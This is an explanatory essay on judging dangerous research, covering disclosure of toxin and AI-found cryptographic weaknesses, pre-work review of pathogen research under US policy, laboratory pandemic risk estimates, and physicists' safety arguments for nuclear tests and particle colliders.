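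Lewis and colleagues think the case favoured at least limited disclosure. Botulinum toxin does not spread from person to person, and past weapons programmes struggled to distribute even very lethal toxins over large areas. The worst plausible outcome was a new terrorist weapon, which would do far less harm than a pandemic of vaccine-resistant smallpox. They also quote a warning from a commentary on the reassessment that scientists must not use security as an excuse to hold back competitors.

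### Cryptography now in use

In July 2026, Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and a shortened version of AES because neither affected a system in use. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December do affect cryptography that protects the internet today. Researchers at each company found them separately while testing unreleased models. The researchers wanted to learn what the models could do before release, and to give defenders time if the models found weaknesses.

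The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They have not published their methods, the names of the affected algorithms or the exact dates of the discoveries.

NSA, the American code-making and code-breaking agency, and two other US agencies issued the first public warning on 2 December. They announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist quantum computers. It also told them to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that many websites use.

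The timing of the government warning confused people. Cryptographers were already worried about AI, and *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* (Wheatley, 2026) had reported that some of them had formed a new group. On 30 November, Anthropic had also published a theoretical quantum attack on certain forms of post-quantum cryptography. Readers of the warning could not tell whether the danger was to the old systems or to their replacements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

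Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cleared up part of the confusion on 3 December. He told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, that it concerned algorithms "currently in use", and that it was separate from Anthropic's published attack. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

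This is stronger evidence than the companies' word alone, but the British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Outside cryptographers still cannot check the findings. If the companies and agencies have misjudged how serious the weaknesses are, as the Californian scientists misjudged toxin H, few people could tell.

Secrecy harms defenders less here than it did with toxin H, though, because they already have a replacement. A bank can switch to post-quantum cryptography without knowing how the attack on its old system works, but scientists could not easily develop an antitoxin without the toxin or its sequence. Overestimating the danger would also do limited harm, because the bank would only be making an expensive change earlier than necessary, and governments already wanted it to switch eventually.

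Governments had planned the switch for years because of quantum computers, so the findings mainly changed the timing. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to move their systems by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse used the discovery to insist that the deadline is not optional.

### Was creating the danger justified?

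One defence of such work is that a demonstration can settle disputes that theory leaves open. The ferret experiments support this defence best, but they settled the question only for ferrets. The public cared about people, in whom nobody could ethically repeat the experiments. The horsepox work had little dispute left to settle. A working attack on a cipher can settle a dispute completely, but only for people who are allowed to see it.

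Demonstrations may also prompt people to build defences. The cryptography findings are the clearest example, because commitments with specific dates followed within days. Mousepox offers some support, although its influence is hard to separate from that of the anthrax letters. An attack on a cipher differs from an engineered virus because, as the two companies point out, the weaknesses have always existed in the mathematics. Their researchers created knowledge of how to exploit them, which somebody could steal, but no object that could escape and spread.

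The main objections are that the work creates the danger it is supposed to reveal and that theory would often have been enough. A case can support one objection without the other. The ferret experiments, for example, created a new hazard, but theory could not have replaced them. The table leaves out toxin H because nobody created it.

| Case | Could theory have replaced the demonstration? | Main gain for defenders |
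|---|---|---|
| Mousepox | Probably, if the right specialists had looked | A warning to other laboratories, and some impetus for smallpox drugs |
| H5N1 in ferrets | Not with confidence | Mutations to watch for |
| Horsepox | Largely | A candidate vaccine |
| Toxic molecules | Largely | A warning to chemists who use AI |
| Cryptography | No, because the theoretical work produces the attack | A faster move to safer systems |

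Horsepox supports the objection most clearly, because the demonstration added little to what experts already believed and gave practical help to skilled attackers. Cryptography supports the defence most strongly. The toxic molecules also support it modestly, since the scientists gave their warning without making any of them. Mousepox supports both sides, because specialists could have foreseen the danger, but the people doing the experiment did not, and others might have repeated their mistake. The ferret experiments are the hardest to judge. They answered a real question, but defenders could do little with the answer that they were not already doing, so the case for running them was weak.

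No known attack has used any of the biological or chemical results. That is mildly reassuring, but a few cases over about 25 years provide very little evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in a century.

Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that researchers should be cautious about disclosing discoveries but should not slow their research, because nobody can assume that a few laboratories or one country will keep mathematical discoveries to themselves. The two separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support this view because they suggest that other developers with similarly capable models could also find the weaknesses, although they do not show that criminals could.

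The chance that someone else will get the same result can be large even if each laboratory is unlikely to. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of stumbling on a dangerous virus over the next decade. The chance that at least one does is about 65%:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

This favours an early warning. But suppose ten laboratories are deciding whether to make such a virus on purpose, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the benefits outweigh the danger. The chance that at least one goes ahead is also about 65%, even if most of them judge correctly. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*, and it is a reason not to leave the decision to individual laboratories.

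## What can a review before the work begins find out?

Since the 1970s, scientists and governments have tried to stop laboratories from deciding alone whether to take large risks, usually by asking a panel to review the proposal before the work begins. The panel can learn what the researchers intend to do, what precautions they will take and what went wrong in similar work, but it has to guess the result, as the first such review did.

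### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape, settle in people and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

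In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked laboratories everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The following February, about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that the research should continue under strict guidelines (Congressional Research Service, *Mirror Life*, 2025).

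The scientists who first assessed the hazards of recombinant DNA research had almost no measurements of the danger, so they ranked experiments by how bad the worst outcome seemed and matched the precautions to the ranking. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules that set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for the riskier work, and banned a few kinds of experiment.

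NIH scientists then tested Berg's fear directly. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in rodents but does not infect people. *Molecular Cloning of Polyoma Virus DNA in Escherichia coli* (1979), by Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, describes how they put the virus's DNA into *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice. They worked in a maximum-containment laboratory because nobody yet knew whether the fear was justified. The bacteria did not infect the mice. In related experiments, some preparations of the engineered DNA infected mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself.

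NIH had started to relax the rules shortly before the paper appeared, partly because other studies had shown that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the gut. By the early 1980s, NIH had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments. Biologists have since done a huge number of these experiments, and no known epidemic has come from an engineered laboratory bacterium.

This is strong evidence that ordinary recombinant DNA work is much safer than people feared in 1974. The polyoma experiments contribute only part of it, because they tested one virus in one weakened strain of bacteria. A few hundred healthy mice also cannot rule out a rare event. If one mouse in 100 would catch the infection, 300 mice would still all escape it about 5% of the time:

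0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

In 1979 Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon asked in *Nature* whether the experiments had assessed all the risks. Their question was reasonable, because some of the injections had caused infection.

None of this shows that the pause was a mistake. In 1974 nobody had the evidence that later reassured people, and the pause delayed research by only months, although the strict rules delayed some virus researchers by years. The Asilomar participants also set deliberate misuse aside. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to develop biological weapons with genetic engineering, and safety rules for academic laboratories could not affect it.

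### Experiments of concern

The Asilomar rules were about accidents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, a committee of the US National Research Council turned to misuse in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), and named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that a panel should discuss before anyone began them. Much of that list survives in the US policy of July 2026, which forbids federal funding for work likely to have one of seven outcomes:

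| Outcome | 2004: review first | 2026: no federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a vaccine ineffective | Yes | Yes, and the same for natural immunity |
| Makes a microbe resistant to treatment | Yes | Yes |
| Helps a microbe escape detection | Yes | Yes, combined with resistance |
| Makes a microbe more harmful | Yes | Yes |
| Makes it spread more easily | Yes | Yes, or makes it more stable |
| Changes which hosts it infects | Yes | Yes |
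| Makes it usable as a weapon | Yes | Not listed separately |
| Makes people, animals or plants more susceptible | No | Yes |
| Recreates an extinct microbe | No | Yes |

A list of outcomes is quick to use, but the reviewer still has to predict the experiment's outcome. In 2012 the US government narrowed the task by requiring review only when an experiment fell into one of seven categories and used one of 15 named microbes and toxins. Any scientist can check those names in a minute, but the mousepox virus was not among them, so the Australian experiment would not have needed this review even if somebody had foreseen the result.

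Once a proposal qualifies for review, the panel weighs its risks against its benefits. Many panels use a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The grid makes reviewers consider both likelihood and severity, but it can put very different risks in the same box. Suppose one box covers every accident that has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would kill more than 10,000 people. An accident with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing 20,000 people belongs in that box, and its expected toll is 10 deaths. An accident with the same chance of killing 20 million people belongs there too, although its expected toll is 10,000 deaths.

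The benefits are at least as hard to judge. For *High Risk Research* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed expert opinion and published studies on making potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous. It found broad consensus that the work carries safety and security risks. It also found that the work had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

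### US rules in December 2026

In May 2024, the US government combined its earlier rules into one policy with two categories. Category 1 covered research with listed microbes and toxins that others could directly misuse. Category 2 covered work expected to make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. According to COGR, an association of research universities, Category 2 work also needed approval from a committee of the Department of Health and Human Services. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus in a *New York Times* article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than earlier guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

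On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials by executive order to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. NIH ended its support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest.

The replacement came out on 20 July 2026, and its authors describe it as a shift from lists to risk. It covers any biological agent, so it would have caught the mousepox experiment if somebody had predicted the result. A proposal that might qualify goes through these steps:

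1. The lead scientist judges whether the work could have one of the seven outcomes and signs a statement.
2. If it could, the scientist and a panel of at least five people at the same institution write a first analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If the funding agency is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiments to avoid the prohibited outcome.
4. A single national board, independent of the funders, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
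5. The institution checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

The national board may also audit up to 25% of scientists' declarations that their work raises no concern. Scientists who fail to identify or report dangerous work can lose their funding and be barred from federal life sciences grants for up to five years.

Rules without lists are harder to interpret. Lipsitch says officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Even if she is wrong, a scientist who faces a five-year ban for missing a danger may also drop harmless work.

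The projects already on hold give some support to this worry. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, about half of the 40 projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some others study antibodies and have no direct connection to a pathogen.

The review system is still not fully in place. Funding agencies had 90 days to set up the national board and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance, although another passage of the policy allows them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until the agency has its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, included NIH notices from mid-November but no such guidance. On 24 November it still advised institutions to watch for it. The old policy is gone, and NIH has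 probably not yet reviewed anything under the new one.

NIH also plans to replace the rules that grew out of Asilomar, which cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy for all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk research. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), the policy would also cover toxins, prions and natural microbes that cause human disease. Public comment closed on 19 October, and the policy remains a draft.

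### What reviews have found

Reviewers have rarely found anything to worry about. The sociologist Brian Rappert collected the figures in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*:

| Reviewer | Reviewed | Flagged | Refused on security grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | Not given |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | 0 |
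| Wellcome Trust, to the end of 2006 | Grant proposals | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Grant proposals | 2 | 0 |

The Wellcome Trust did turn down both of its later cases, but it did so because the science was weak. During these years the United States spent billions of dollars more on biodefence, which should have produced more research of this kind.

The simplest explanation is that very little research is dangerous. Rappert thinks the review process matters too. Reviewers look at one experiment at a time, and their instructions require them to weigh benefits against harms but don't explain how. In the system that the US biosecurity board proposed in 2007, the lead scientist did the first check. The board expected this check to be quick because it assumed few projects would qualify. Meanwhile, many organisations complained that scientists did not know how others could misuse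 their work. Rappert also points out that reviewers publish little about their decisions, which makes it hard to learn from them.

We can't tell from the figures alone which explanation is right. If one in 1,000 of the Nature submissions was dangerous, there were 74 and the editors missed more than half. If it was one in 100,000, there was probably one at most, and nearly all 28 flags were false alarms. One way to find out more would be to have a second panel with different expertise review a sample of approved proposals. Another would be to slip test proposals with known dangers into the review.

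The known failures suggest that reviews missed things. NIH paid for the bird flu experiments in ferrets, and the national argument about them began only when the results were ready to publish. Oversight of pathogen research has changed since. By December 2025, federal departments had carried out all but nine of the 58 recommendations that GAO made over a decade on the research's safety and security. But outsiders still cannot easily judge the reviews. GAO found that HHS tells other federal bodies, but not the public, how many projects with certain higher-risk pathogens it supports and how it reduces their risks. In 2023 GAO asked HHS to explain who does the reviews and how they apply the criteria, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

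### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

In the dispute over influenza research, experts who worked from laboratory accident records reached risk estimates that differed by a factor of millions, even though having such records should make accidents easier to assess than misuse.

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby made their estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They multiplied three numbers:

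expected deaths per laboratory per year = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

One estimate of the risk from research on contagious new flu viruses used records from American high-containment laboratories, which showed four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Epidemic models gave a 5% to 60% chance that an infection with such a virus would spread widely. Together these figures give a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work. If such a pandemic killed between about 20 million and more than a billion people, the expected toll would be 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

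Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that the general record did not apply to his laboratory. It was purpose-built, the ferrets lived in sealed cabinets, and the staff were experienced, wore respirators and had been vaccinated against H5N1. Anyone exposed could take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. Fouchier reduced the probability to account for each protection and concluded that the work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

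Fouchier's probability is between 3 million and 30 million times lower than the one Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated. The gap comes from two choices about the accident itself, not from the death toll, which affects only how bad a pandemic would be.

An assessor has to decide which laboratories to count. Fouchier is right that a careful laboratory should do better than average. But the more narrowly the assessor defines "laboratories like this one", the fewer years of experience there are to count. Ten years without an infection at a single laboratory is very little evidence about whether it will have one in the next thousand years.

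The other is whether the protections fail independently. Suppose there are four, and each one stops nine accidents out of ten. If they fail independently, only one accident in 10,000 gets past all four. But suppose that one time in 100 a single mistake defeats them all, for example because the staff do not know that they are handling a dangerous virus. Then about one accident in 100 gets through:

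0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discovered that one of its laboratories had unknowingly sent out a sample of a mild bird flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Vaccination would still protect someone who handled such a sample, so not all of Fouchier's protections would fail at once. But a figure of 33 billion years requires the protections to fail almost independently of one another, and no laboratory has evidence that they do. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more believable for an average laboratory, and probably too pessimistic for Fouchier's.

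The US government had paused funding for some of this work in 2014. In its study for NIH, Gryphon Scientific found the data on human error in laboratories too poor for a trustworthy estimate of the absolute risk. It mostly compared an altered virus with the unaltered virus in the same laboratory. The unknown accident rate is the same for both, so it cancels out:

relative risk = (accident rate × harm from altered virus) / (accident rate × harm from original virus)

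A reviewer can learn from this which experiments add the most danger, but not whether the original danger was acceptable. Even so, the US biosecurity board used Gryphon's work in 2016, when it advised that only a small subset of such experiments needed extra oversight. Reviewers could agree on which experiments to worry about without settling the dispute over the 33-billion-year figure.

### Two reviews from other fields

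Stanford's Ethics and Society Review asks researchers to think about harm to society and change their plans, whereas biologists usually ask a panel to approve or refuse a project. *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues in *PNAS*, describes the review's first year. Researchers had to complete it before they could receive money from a large university grant programme for AI research. They wrote a short statement on how their work might harm society and what they would do about it. Faculty from several disciplines then read the statement and discussed changes with the researchers if they saw a problem.

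The panel reviewed 41 proposals. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, misuse, and who was represented in the data. Of the 26 researchers who answered a survey, all were willing to go through the review again, and 15 (58%) felt it had influenced the design of their project. Stanford has since extended the review to other grant programmes.

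These are good results for a review that requires only a few pages of writing from each team. But the survey measured what researchers thought of the process, and people whose grants depend on a panel may be reluctant to criticize it. Nobody has shown that the changed projects did less harm. Showing that would require a comparison group and years of measurement.

The British SPICE project (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) went through a different kind of review, a *stage-gate review*, in which a project must meet set conditions before moving to its next phase. Its scientists were studying whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. They wanted to test one piece of the equipment by pumping about 150 litres of water, which could not affect the climate, up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above an airfield.

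The research council that managed the grant would not release the money for the test until an independent panel had considered five conditions. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten describe them in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). The team had to:

- identify the safety risks and keep them acceptable
- comply with the relevant regulations
- explain the purpose of the test clearly to the public
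- describe how the technology might be used and what effects it might have
- find out what the public and other interested groups thought

In June 2011 the panel was satisfied with safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three. The council postponed the test that September, while environmental groups were campaigning against it. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, called the test off. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a possible conflict of interest over a patent application filed by people involved in the project. The computer modelling and laboratory work continued.

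The SPICE panel considered where the research direction might lead as well as the physical hazard of the balloon. On that hazard alone, a panel would have approved the balloon quickly. The wider review took longer, which gave time for the patent to become an issue. But the panel could not determine whether cooling the planet this way would be dangerous, because even the test would not have answered that question. Stanford's method suits large numbers of mostly harmless proposals. A stage gate takes far more work, which makes sense when one step would commit people to a controversial direction.

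### What a panel cannot see

A proposal describes what the researchers expect. Jackson and Ramshaw expected to make a contraceptive for mice, and an honest proposal would have described that. Reviewers can ask what else might happen, but only about possibilities that one of them can imagine. The US policy therefore requires scientists to keep checking as results come in, although a surprising result may already exist by then.

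The people most able to imagine the surprises usually work in the same field as the lead scientist. They may want to do similar experiments, depend on the same funders or review each other's papers. Outsiders have less of a stake but are easier to persuade. The 2026 policy bars anyone with a conflict of interest from the local panel and the national board, and adds experts in security, law enforcement and ethics to the board. But the lead scientist still makes the first judgement, with a grant at stake. If the scientist wrongly answers "no", the national board has at most a 25% chance each year of catching the mistake in a random audit.

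Even an excellent panel controls only the laboratories that answer to it, so the unilateralist's curse remains. If each of ten laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. To reduce that to 5%, each laboratory would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5%.

The term "unilateralist's curse" comes from Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The problem arises even if nobody is reckless, because the laboratory that acts is the one that most overestimates the benefits. Suppose an experiment would do $128 million more harm than good, and each laboratory's estimate of its value is typically off by about $100 million in either direction. A single laboratory has a 10% chance of thinking the experiment worthwhile. But the most optimistic of ten laboratories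 will, on average, overestimate its value by about $154 million and so expect a net benefit of about $26 million.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the others have decided. If the ten laboratories went ahead only if at least six voted in favour, the chance of wrongly approving the experiment would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000. Requiring all ten to agree would reduce that chance further, but it would increase the risk of blocking a beneficial experiment. If each laboratory had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to such an experiment, there would be a 65% chance that at least one blocked it.

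These numbers hold only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed paper, a vote adds much less protection. The laboratories also need some way to hold a vote, which a national board can provide for those it covers. A Senate bill, the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would give such a board a legal basis.

The current US ban applies to federally funded research. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must also report dangerous work funded by others, but one that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Other countries make their own rules, and the Congressional Research Service warns that a US-only pause could encourage scientists to move abroad.

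## How far can theory settle whether an experiment is dangerous?

Scientists can sometimes calculate what an experiment will produce, where a review panel would have to guess. Physicists have done this for the worst outcomes proposed, including the destruction of the Earth. Theory is the safest way to investigate a hazard because it doesn't require creating the hazard. But people make mistakes, and when the risk they calculate is very small, the chance of an error in the calculation may be much larger than the risk itself.

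### Could a nuclear bomb ignite the atmosphere?

While designing the first atomic bombs, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an explosion could set off nuclear fusion in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb made some air hot enough for fusion, and that fusion made the surrounding air hot enough to fuse too, the reaction might spread around the world.

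Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller explained why this would not happen in a Los Alamos report of 1946, known as LA-602. It dates from a year after the first nuclear test, so it may not show exactly how physicists reasoned beforehand. The method is simple in outline. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses heat, so they compared the two at each temperature:

safety factor = energy lost / energy produced

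Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that the nuclei react every time they touch and that every reaction releases a large amount of energy. The hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off radiation. Most of this radiation passes through the surrounding air without heating it.

The safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, so the reaction would die out. But it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above 100 billion degrees, and the physicists called this the "only disquieting feature" of their result. They were also confident because heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres, and even then the hot electrons would lose additional energy by colliding with light. They wrote in their summary, in a passage quoted in Inside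 Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that the losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains".

They also acknowledged that the air might burn in some more complicated way that they had not considered, and that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through its shock and radioactivity. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, they recommended further work. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore laboratory, studied the problem again and concluded that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans. The oceans would burn only if they held about 20 times more deuterium (heavy hydrogen) than they do and a bomb of 20 million megatons started the reaction.

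*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) recounts a 1959 interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent could find nothing in LA-602 that would produce such a figure, and asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos. Bethe replied that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large.

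Bethe's reply fits the method of comparing energy gains with losses. The comparison shows that the air cannot ignite if the assumptions are right, but it does not give the probability that they are wrong.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, Los Alamos scientists detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that they predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and got 15. The fuel contained two isotopes, or forms, of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to feed the fusion reaction and lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing, but the lithium-7 reacted too and greatly increased the yield.

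*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses Bravo as an example of a good theory with a bad model. The designers understood nuclear physics very well and knew that a mistake could be serious, but they left an important reaction out of their model of the bomb.

The fallout from the Castle Bravo test exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, an official history, show that the bomb's lithium fuel, which is usually blamed, was only partly responsible. Before the test, the safety planners had asked the designers for the most likely yield and the largest they thought possible. On 18 February, the designers replied that it could reach 15 megatons. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, wanted an even larger margin when he decided how far away the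 aircraft should stay. This may have saved lives, because the cautious limit protected people from an error the designers did not know they had made.

The planners' cautious limit for the yield did not protect the islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout would have reached them even at the predicted yield. One of these writers worked at Los Alamos and the other for a US defence agency, so they are not neutral, but a 7-megaton test later in the series supports them because it produced a cloud of similar height. The winds over Bikini differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, but in the wrong direction, and the bomb stood on a reef, which added heavy debris to the cloud. The planners also needed a cautious limit for where the fallout would land.

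Bravo also shows that a safety factor of 1.6 could be too small. The bomb was at least twice as powerful as predicted, and an error that large would have eliminated the margin in LA-602 if its figures had been best estimates. But LA-602 used deliberately pessimistic figures, so the true margin was larger.

### Has nature already done the experiment?

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. After some alarming press reports, the laboratory's director asked four physicists to review three ways in which it might destroy the Earth:

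- The collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the planet.
- Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might start a change to a more stable one. This *vacuum decay* would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- The collisions might make a *strangelet*, a lump of hypothetical "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

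Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found theoretical reasons to dismiss the three scenarios they considered. For example, gravity in the collisions would be far too weak to form a black hole, and a strangelet would be dangerous only if four unlikely things were true: strange matter was stable, even very small lumps of it lasted long enough, the collider could make them, and they were negatively charged. Positively charged strangelets would be harmless because ordinary nuclei would repel them.

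They also had evidence that did not depend so heavily on theory. *Cosmic rays* are fast particles from space, and they have been colliding with each other and with stars, planets and moons for billions of years. Such collisions have happened about 10⁴⁷ times, using iron nuclei at similar energies, in the part of the universe from which vacuum decay could have reached us. RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its lifetime. If none of the natural collisions caused vacuum decay, the chance that RHIC would do so is roughly at most:

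(2 × 10¹¹) / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

Gold nuclei are much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, which weakens the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, still an extremely small number.

This is strong evidence because it holds even if physicists have the wrong theory. If an undiscovered law of nature made such collisions dangerous, it would apply to natural collisions too. LA-602, by contrast, depends for its conclusion on its authors having thought of every important reaction.

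The natural experiment has to resemble the artificial one, though, and for strangelets this is hard to establish. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates is usually moving fast and may break up in the rock. A collider smashes two beams together head-on, so its products can be nearly at rest. Jaffe and colleagues calculated what the Moon's survival shows after allowing for many strangelets breaking up:

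| Lunar collisions used for comparison | Upper limit on the chance of disaster over RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit |

They preferred the top row because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies. But the Moon provided less evidence as the comparison came closer to RHIC's actual conditions.

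Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz tried to avoid the problem in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). They considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space, where a slow strangelet could drift into a newly forming star and later destroy it in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see too few supernovae for this to happen often, which limited the chance of disaster to 1 in 50 million over RHIC's lifetime. But the limit doesn't cover a strangelet that lasts only a fraction of a second, which would decay in space long before reaching a star but might have time to start growing at RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues thought this far-fetched but admitted that observation alone could not provide a completely satisfactory limit, and they based their case for safety on theory.

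### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory soon undermined the assumptions that Frank Wilczek, one of the RHIC reviewers, had used to rule out black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN might make tiny black holes. Most physicists expected these to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed that process.

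In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore built an argument in layers, which Ord and colleagues summarise like this:

1. Several different theories predict that such black holes would evaporate quickly.
2. If they did not evaporate, cosmic rays would have made them too. Electrically charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth, so only black holes that shed their charge could be harmless when made by cosmic rays and dangerous when made at the LHC. A black hole that can shed its charge but cannot evaporate is hard to reconcile with known physics.
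3. If stable, neutral black holes existed anyway, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or grow quickly. In the second case, cosmic rays would also have produced black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them. Astronomers see many such stars that are far too old for this to be true.

Each layer matters only if the ones before it fail. The third also solves the speed problem that weakened the Moon argument. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) reached the same conclusion about black holes, and also used RHIC data, which had strengthened the case against strangelets.

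### The observers who survived

The cosmic-ray argument has a less obvious gap, because nobody can observe a disaster that would have killed them. If cosmic disasters destroyed 999 of every 1,000 inhabited planets, everybody still alive would be on a planet that had been safe for billions of years. They would see the same history if there were no such disasters. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare.

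They get around this by looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. No other planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole or strange matter, nor have the planets that astronomers have seen passing in front of other stars, and many stars have survived to a great age. These observations put an upper limit on the risk from black holes and strangelets, but not on the risk from vacuum decay, which travels at the speed of light and so would reach us before we could see it.

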